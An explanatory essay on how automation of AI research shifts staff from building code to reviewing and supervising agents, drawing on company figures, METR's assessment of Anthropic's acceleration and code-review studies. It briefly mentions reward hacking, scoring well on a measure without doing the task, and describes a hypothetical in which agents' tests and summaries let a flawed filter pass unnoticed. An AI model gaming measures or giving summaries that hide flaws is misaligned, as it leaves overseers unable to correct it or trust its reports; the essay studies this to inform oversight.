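# How people's role in AI development moves from builder to reviewer to supervisor, and what happens to their understanding

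## How AI systems are built, and what builders, reviewers and supervisors do

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is all the work of making and improving AI systems, from choosing ideas to training, testing and deployment. For most of the field's history, people wrote the code, started the experiments and read the results themselves. In the last few years, AI systems have taken over a growing part of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this change at its own company in *When AI builds itself*. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves, as at any other technology company. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and in 2025 they started using agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. Anthropic's agents now run their own code and hand hours of work to other agents.

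The work of the people around the agents has also changed, often while their job titles have stayed the same. A builder writes the code or runs the experiment. A reviewer reads work made by an AI system and decides whether to accept it. A supervisor sets goals for agents and handles exceptions, without reading most of the output. Each move from building towards supervising lets one person get more done but leaves them with less first-hand knowledge of the result. It is an open question how much of that knowledge people can give up and still be able to judge what they are making, and answering it requires some familiarity with the work itself.

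### One change, from idea to deployed model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which are set by a program called training code. The code feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times on thousands of chips. The training recipe is everything people choose about this process, such as the text, the settings and the further rounds of training. Breakthroughs in AI are rare. According to Anthropic, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and much of that work is making small changes to the recipe.

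Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted this work into six phases in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026): decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its entries are far too broad to describe what happens inside an AI company. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks and presents the list as a first attempt. An invented example of an ordinary change to a training recipe can illustrate the phases.

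Suppose a team suspects that its training text contains many near-copies of the same documents, and that training on them wastes compute. Chips are scarce and the team has more ideas than it can test, so someone has to *decide* to give this one a few days. Someone also has to *design* the change, which means specifying when two documents count as copies, how large a model to test on, and what result would justify adopting the change. Say the team chooses a simple rule that treats two documents as copies if their first 200 words match, and a filter keeps only one.

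Someone then has to build the filter. Many teams depend on the company's shared code, so nobody edits it directly. The author submits a pull request, a proposed change that others check first. Once a reviewer approves it, the author merges it into the shared code. The filter then processes the text and produces a new dataset.

To *run* the experiment, the team trains two small models that are identical except that one gets the old text and the other gets the filtered text. The team then tests both on the same evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here the tasks are a few hundred programming problems. Epoch AI also counts maintaining large clusters of chips and the models that customers are using as part of this phase. Monitoring a large training run takes experience. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe it as relying on rules of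 thumb and on-the-fly interventions.

The model with filtered text scores higher. The team then *analyses* the result, checking whether the difference is larger than chance alone would produce between two runs, and whether a gain on one kind of problem hides a loss on another. The team *communicates* what it found, and the people responsible for the next large model decide whether to use the filter in the core training run, the long and expensive one that produces the model the company will release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as the work of getting an improvement that far, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. After the core run, the company trains the model further, runs more evaluations, some for safety, and decides whether to deploy it, which means opening it to users.

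The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop in which they form a hypothesis, run an experiment, and use the result to come up with new ideas. They reported that hypotheses came quickly and implementation was the slow part, so a tool that speeds up implementation is very valuable to them. But implementation also keeps researchers working with the code and data for days, and much of what they know about their systems probably comes from that work.

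### The same change, made three times

The 200-word rule has a flaw. Many programmers begin every file with the same long licence notice, so the filter will treat thousands of unrelated programs as duplicates and throw away all but one.

**A builder** has a fair chance of finding this by accident. The builder writes the filter, tries it on a small sample and, because it deletes things, opens some of what it deleted and sees the programs there. The builder then changes the rule to compare whole documents, starts the two training runs, restarts one after a machine fails, and reads some of the wrong answers at the end. By then the builder can explain what the filter does, which rule came before it, why that rule failed, and what nobody tested (perhaps text in languages other than English). The builder still doesn't know everything about the filter, which relies on other people's code that the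 builder has never opened, and a builder in a hurry can also miss the licence notices. But the builder learns most of this without setting out to.

**A reviewer** gives the specification to an agent and soon receives a pull request with a few hundred lines of code, a set of passing tests and a description. The line that takes the opening 200 words is visible, but to catch the flaw, the reviewer has to wonder which documents begin alike. Nothing in the pull request prompts that question, because it contains the code but not the deleted documents. The tests miss the flaw too, because the agent wrote them around the same rule. A careful reviewer comes to understand what the code does and reads the agent's stated reasons for it, but has probably not opened the log of what the agent tried and dropped. This way of working is now common at Anthropic, where engineers direct and review much of the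 code instead of typing it. A second, automated reviewer, also Claude, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them.

**A supervisor** starts with a goal: raise the small model's programming score by cleaning the training text, within a fixed budget of computing power. One agent writes filters, another reviews the pull requests, another launches the runs and restarts them when they fail, and another gathers the results. The next morning, the agents give the supervisor a one-page summary. They tried six filters and recommend adopting the best, which raised the score by two points. That filter is the one with the flaw, but removing the real copies helped more than losing the programs hurt, so the score still rose and no check failed. The supervisor knows the goal, the result, how much computing power the work used, and that the checks passed. If a colleague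 asks why the filter looks only at opening words, the supervisor has to ask an agent. A better supervisor would have asked for a sample of the deleted documents, but would have had to think of it while other summaries were waiting.

In a similar real case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. The engineer saved most of that time but also missed two or three days of learning how those jobs start up and fail. Describing days when everything breaks, an unnamed Anthropic employee said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." We can't tell from one remark how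 many colleagues would say the same.

The roles overlap. Epoch AI rates each task in its list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and the person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. Roughly, builders work at 2 and below, reviewers at 3 and supervisors at 4. But the ratings apply to tasks rather than people, so one researcher may supervise data cleaning and build an evaluation by hand on the same day. Supervisors also often have to intervene. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention.

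### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-made work for errors. The supervisor in the example could have stopped the project at any time with one command, but that was hardly informed control. An outsider who had read every log but had no authority would understand the process without being able to control it. Comprehension is a useful, narrower term for the understanding part of oversight. It means a responsible person's ability to explain what a piece of work does, why it takes the form it does and how it can fail. The supervisor lacked the comprehension of the filter that the builder had.

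The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs, which Chan and colleagues call "oversight demand", and how much people achieve. They distinguish what people achieve from "oversight capacity", the expertise, staff time and tools that would let them achieve it. The distinction matters because capacity can go unused. A reviewer with the skill and time to find the licence-notice flaw who approves the pull request without reading it has capacity but achieves no oversight. A whole company can also leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence. The gap has no natural unit, and people disagree about how much speed or money oversight is worth, so Chan and colleagues examine what would raise or lower demand instead of estimating its absolute level, and they propose metrics for tracking those changes.

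Automation could widen or narrow the gap between the oversight AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on checking, and better AI systems may make fewer errors. But agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, all of which needs review, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose touch with the code. If progress speeds up, each decision will also matter more.

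More output and less hands-on work widen the gap, and both follow from using agents at all. Apart from the hope of fewer errors, nearly everything that would narrow the gap requires someone to choose it, such as reading the logs, paying for monitoring, or using free time to check the work. Chan and colleagues concede in a footnote that this time could go into building a stronger model instead.

### Understanding a model and understanding how it came about

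One reply to the worry about lost understanding is that nobody understood these systems in the first place. This is true of the trained model, whose behavior nobody has ever fully understood. People write the training code, but the training process sets the model's billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, have explained parts of this behavior. Even the builder of the filter cannot say why the new model solves a problem that the old one failed to solve.

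The builder can say that the two models saw different text, what the difference was, and that nothing else changed. This knowledge of how a model came about covers code, data and experiments. No one person had all of it, but for each part of the process a company could usually find somebody who had made that part and could explain it. That understanding is now at risk. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to identify errors.

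This knowledge is more valuable because the model is opaque. If the released model is oddly weak at certain kinds of program, nobody can find the cause by reading its numbers, but someone who knows about the filter knows where to look. Interpreting the evaluation scores requires the same knowledge, since a comparison between two models means little unless somebody is sure what differed between them.

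A stronger objection is that agents may be one more layer between programmers and the machine, like compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers once wrote instructions close to the machine's own. Now they write in higher-level languages, and hardly anyone reads the compiler's translation. Chan and colleagues raise this analogy themselves, noting that higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended, and that compiler bugs are rare. The comparison holds if agents become about as dependable as compilers, but for now it looks strained. A compiler follows fixed rules and doesn't change the program's design, whereas an agent with a loose goal makes design choices that no person specified, like the 200-word rule. Agents can also go wrong in ways compilers don't, such as reward hacking, which means scoring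 well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to measure.

### Recursive self-improvement

An agent that writes a filter for the next model's training text is already helping to build its successor. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger idea that AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. On Epoch AI's scale, this would presumably mean a score of 5 on every task the successor depends on, including choosing what to work on. Epoch AI says future systems might improve by routes unlike present-day research, which a list of today's tasks would not cover.

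No company has fully automated AI development. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

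The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviews. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control of development, and that much of the speed-up comes from researchers using AI models as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), took METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reported some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger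 part.

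## How much of the work AI now does inside the leading companies

Most of what outsiders know about how much work AI does inside the leading companies comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases and is too thin to measure how far the automation of AI R&D has gone or to forecast where it is heading. The companies also count different things. Some of their numbers are shares of code, some are days of work, and some are employees' guesses about their own speed, so a higher number at one company doesn't necessarily mean that AI does more of the work there.

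### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged to production, meaning into the software the company runs. Anthropic bases this figure on the number of merged lines it can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher share, 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, much of which presumably never reaches production. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that ordinary software generates automatically. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the merged code, but outsiders can't tell how much less.

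Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which counts merged code. Code may also count as AI-generated whether a tool finished a line while a programmer typed or an agent wrote a whole file from a one-sentence request. The programmer who typed half of each line knows far more about the result than the one who requested the file.

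Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code committed to the relevant repositories, the shared stores where a company keeps its code. The gain would be tenfold if each engineer wrote as much as before and AI added nine times that amount of equally valuable code, but Redwood Research guessed lower because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. This argument is strongest for throwaway scripts. It is weaker for merged code, which somebody had to approve, although approval means less when changes arrive faster than people can read them.

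Anthropic's other measure is the number of lines of code each engineer merges per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so engineers have no direct reason to pad their code.

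It is unclear how large the overstatement is. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to model what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' productivity, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In a simple case from the discussion, an engineer spends half the week writing code and half on everything else, and each finished change needs the two in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time at all, the engineer could finish only twice as many changes. In general, if coding takes up a share *c* of the week, making it instant multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *c*). An eightfold rise in output would then require engineers to have spent at least seven-eighths of their time writing code, which is hard to believe.

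More likely, the proportions changed. Once code takes little effort to produce, people write more of it for each idea, or try ideas they would otherwise have dropped. A team can then test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. One of Anthropic's own examples fits this explanation. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they got rid of the errors without saving anyone four years of work.

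### Days of work and levels of automation

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, where a week of work may consist of reading results and end in a one-line change. OpenAI instead measures its agents' work in days, and in September 2026 it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents would be doing about three quarters of the work if the two kinds of day were worth the same. But agents and people do different mixes of work, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of what people delegated to agents. The ratio can also rise when agents try more things. In the earlier example of the training filter, the agents built six filters and recommended one, and the other five would have used agent time too.

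Anthropic has since tried to measure whole tasks. On September 17, 2026, it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI R&D the AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main result, that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

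Anthropic graded its work on Epoch AI's scale, and "leads" is its label for level 4, where a person makes a general request and then supervises. It doesn't mean that Claude chose the task. At level 3, "collaborates", the person directs the AI closely. According to Mint, more than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels. Since 26% was at level 4, at least 64% was at level 3, and less than 10% was at the lower levels. None was at level 5, full autonomy. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) likewise reports no fully autonomous work in the areas that Anthropic measured.

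If these grades are roughly right, people at Anthropic worked as reviewers for most of their R&D in August and as supervisors for about a quarter of it, up from almost none in February. These are the most direct published figures on how people's roles have changed, and the speed of the change is more striking than its current size.

The grades are also fairly uncertain. Anthropic calls the measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype. It draws on Slack messages and other internal records, so it will be least reliable for work that people didn't write about. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give a month of planning relative to a five-minute fix, and where "close direction" ends and "a general request" begins. Moving that line slightly could shift several points from one level to the other. The number of agents is less open to interpretation. In August, about 30,000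 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

### What employees report about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work that becomes possible when code is easy to produce. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

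If AI makes each researcher four times as productive, the company's overall progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips, and a researcher who works faster doesn't get more of them. The size of the company's speedup is disputed. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would double overall progress only if they were roughly ten times larger than the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate. Ten times the observed gain would be about fortyfold, and if that meant researchers doing all their work 40 times faster, Redwood Research would expect progress to far more than double. It guesses that researchers doing all their work five times faster would be enough to double progress.

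By that calculation, a real fourfold gain in March would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. Redwood Research's title continues "I would radically shorten my timelines", but its "if" signals considerable doubt that the gain was real. Employees may have overestimated, or may have been thinking of the parts of the job where Claude helps most. How to interpret the poll depends on what respondents took "productive" to mean.

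METR had criticised an earlier survey on similar grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated R&D, based partly on an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including this survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because its sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR disagreed with its framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and it recommended a larger sample and different framing.

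Another of METR's reasons was that it had seen how badly people judge their own productivity. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is out of date, because the trial tested the tools of early 2025, before agents took over much of the coding. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication and extension of the trial, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on how AI speeds up developers. The misjudgement still matters, and Anthropic itself cites METR's research on it when discounting its own March poll.

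Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have kept rising. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. The trend may be more informative than the level if people misjudge themselves in about the same way each time, but nobody has established that they do.

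### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study avoids some of these problems because its staff could compare what people told them with internal records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

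METR held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, headcount, spending on agents, and figures on code and pull requests. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

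For its main measurement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio of the two growth rates varied with the choice of models and methods, from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

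The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models still inside the company. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

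METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based on more than this calculation. Most of the project's staff came to believe that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and some disagreement remained within the team. They had reason to be cautious because returns to research usually diminish and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

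That input may be AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up (not 80% of the work). If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then on the simplest reading its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but the surveys have the weaknesses already described, so the public case for the 80% depends heavily on METR's judgement.

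AI made this contribution mainly by assisting researchers, and Sam McCandlish interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone. That fits the grades Anthropic published in September, which put most work at "collaborates" and none at full autonomy. A company can apparently double its pace while people still direct most of the work, though they may not understand it as well as before.

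The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a computer can check the answer. For example, in a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that none of these figures is the speed-up one would get in real training. Likewise, faster progress on AECI does not necessarily mean equally fast progress on work with vaguer goals.

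METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, because causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's progress, or because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which makes later progress look fast. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and because AECI has sometimes understated how much models' real-world impact grew. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

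### What Anthropic redacted, and what it published in August

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, though METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

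In the post that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety concern, but it would apply to almost any strong evidence of acceleration, so outsiders will probably face the same problem with later assessments. Even the missing evidence may not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

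In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was strictly consistent with that figure, but most readers would have taken it to mean something well below two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

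The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy counts acceleration as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating R&D. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

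METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a more moderate view of the models Anthropic had on July 15. It agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models. A threshold of exactly two is an awkward basis for a decision when the best outside estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3.

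### Why these figures don't measure understanding

These numbers don't measure how well people at Anthropic understand their systems, so none would fall straight away if that understanding disappeared. The pull request for the faulty training filter in the earlier example adds the same few hundred lines to the total whether the reviewer opens the deleted documents or approves the change unread. It would count as work that AI "leads" if a person supervised it, even if that person couldn't explain it afterwards. The filter also raised the model's test score, so a measure like AECI would show progress. The staff polls asked people how much they produced, and someone can produce 12 times as much without being able to explain most of it.

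Some of the numbers would look better if people understood less. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding out why an agent chose a particular rule merges fewer lines that day than a colleague who doesn't. Counting how often people correct their agents doesn't solve this problem, because corrections become rarer both when agents improve and when people stop checking the work closely.

To measure how well staff understand the changes they approve, a company would have to question them. It could pick merged changes at random, ask whoever approved each one to explain it, and check the answers against the code and logs. None of the figures above comes from such a test.

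## From builder to reviewer: why people cannot read all the code

When an agent writes a change, the review may be the only time a person looks at the code before it goes into production. So where AI writes most of the code, much of what people know about it depends on how carefully they review it. But code review was a fairly limited check even before agents, and it relied on people writing code slowly enough for their colleagues to keep up.

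### What code review does

Software teams once inspected code in long meetings, going through a program line by line. Modern code review is lighter. The author posts a change in a shared tool, and a colleague compares the old code with the new and comments on particular lines. The colleague approves the change once the author has dealt with the comments. Google made this compulsory early in its history. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 25,000 developers there made over 20,000 changes each workday, typically with one reviewer per change. The early employee who introduced the practice mainly wanted to force developers to write code that others could understand.

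Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. But when they classified 570 comments from real reviews, only 14% were about defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a case the author had forgotten. The largest group, with twice as many comments as the defect group, suggested cleaner or more readable code. The second-largest was questions and answers about what a change did and why.

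The developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said reviews turned up few serious problems because understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing. Finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of the developers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review. Reviewers who didn't know the code tended to look for obvious bugs, and some commented on formatting while missing security problems.

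Review also spreads knowledge of the system. All but one of the interviewed developers mentioned learning as a reason for review, and one manager used reviews to train "backup developers" for code that only one or two experts knew. But only 8% of the surveyed programmers ranked learning first. A team that judged its reviews only by the bugs they caught could lose this shared knowledge without noticing.

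McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied whether code review affects finished software. For four releases from three large open-source projects, they counted the defects that developers fixed in each component during the six months after release. Components where people had reviewed few of the changes tended to have more defects, by up to two, but the link was statistically clear in only two of the four releases.

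The researchers then looked only at components where every change had gone through review. In all three releases with enough data, components had more defects if more of their changes had passed without discussion. In one release, components where authors had approved at least 84% of their own changes had an estimated five additional defects. These are correlations, and neglect of the code could explain part of them. In one project, the code that got almost no discussion included parts kept only for compatibility with an older version, and the team may have stopped caring about those parts. Still, the results suggest that approving a change does little good unless somebody has engaged with it.

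### Amdahl's law and a reviewer's day

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, extends the earlier calculation about instant coding to any gain in speed:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the accelerated part used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. Suppose writing the code takes 60% of the time needed to finish a change, and everything else, such as reviewing and testing, takes 40%. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.17. However fast the writing becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

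A change that used to take ten hours now takes 4.6, and four of those hours are work that hasn't sped up. That work has grown from 40% of the total to 87%. Cutting those four hours to two would raise the speedup from 2.17 times to 3.85 times, far more than an even faster coding agent could add. So a team that wants more output has a strong reason to spend less time on review, even if everyone on it thinks review is important.

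Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff began to push more code across the organisation. Code volume is also growing outside the company. GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

The calculation also underestimates the reviewer's work, because it covers only a single change. If each engineer finishes more changes, or larger ones, the total amount to read grows. Estimating one person's reading load requires a starting volume and a reading speed.

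The table's starting volume comes from open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the median regular contributor added or deleted about 6,260 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024, or roughly 100 per working day. The review speed comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. The table assumes that every change gets one reviewer and that each engineer reads as much as one colleague writes.

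| Situation | Lines to read per day | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI projects, early 2024 | 100 | 0.5 |
| The same projects, spring 2026 | 280 | 1.4 |
| Eight times the early-2024 volume | 800 | 4 |
| The same, with two reviewers per change | 1,600 | 8 |

If Anthropic's engineers merged about 100 lines of code a day before that number rose eightfold, reading everything once would now take half of every working day. If they started from 200 lines, it would take the whole day. Anthropic hasn't published the number of lines, so the real load could be well above or below these estimates.

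Some of those lines don't need careful reading, because ordinary software generated them or they repeat a familiar pattern. But reading 200 lines an hour doesn't guarantee understanding. At that rate or slower, the developers in Kemerer and Paulk's data found only a little more than half of the defects in their own programs. A colleague who has never seen the code would presumably need longer.

### What a team gives up when it can't read everything

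A team in this position can slow down until the code fits the reading time. If each engineer can spare two hours a day for review, each can take in 400 lines, so the team gives up half of the 800 lines per engineer that its agents could produce. This is the only solution that doesn't reduce the team's understanding, but it is also the least attractive to a company racing its competitors, because the company can easily count the lost output but not the understanding it keeps.

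Skimming is the easiest alternative because reviewers can do it without telling anyone. A reviewer who reads 800 lines in the old half-hour is reading 1,600 lines an hour, eight times the recommended limit. McIntosh and colleagues counted any review faster than 200 lines an hour as hasty, and in one of the releases they studied, components with more hasty reviews had more defects. At 1,600 lines an hour, a reviewer may notice a badly named variable or a missing test. The flawed training filter from the earlier example, which treats documents as copies if their first 200 words match, looks tidy and would probably get through, and the record would show that a person had approved it.

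If the team reads a random eighth of the changes properly and skips the rest, people understand the changes they read and know which ones they skipped. Sampling works well for catching repeated mistakes. If an agent makes the same error in one change out of ten, someone who reads 20 random changes has an 88% chance of seeing it. But a single flawed change, like the filter, has a seven-in-eight chance of going unread, so sampling suits work where one mistake does limited damage.

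A team could instead read only the risky changes. This makes sense where the risk is obvious, such as in code that handles passwords or launches large training runs. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Maja Trębacz of OpenAI notes that different parts of a codebase need different levels of scrutiny. But somebody has to judge the risk before anyone has read the change. The filter is a short piece of data cleaning that most people would rank as low risk, yet it determines what the next model learns from. Over time, people would also know little of the code around the parts marked as risky, so they would get worse at judging risk.

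Most companies will probably combine these methods and have AI review the rest. Some staff at the leading companies already read very little code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One person's account doesn't show how common this is, and the companies don't publish how thoroughly their staff review code. Open-source projects provide better data because their reviews are public.

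### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The others are larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft, for which the researchers included only AI-related repositories. They compared pull requests merged from October 2025 to June 2026 with those merged in the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in general use. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. The study is part of a paper that proposes comprehension audits, in which staff would have to explain their work to an examiner.

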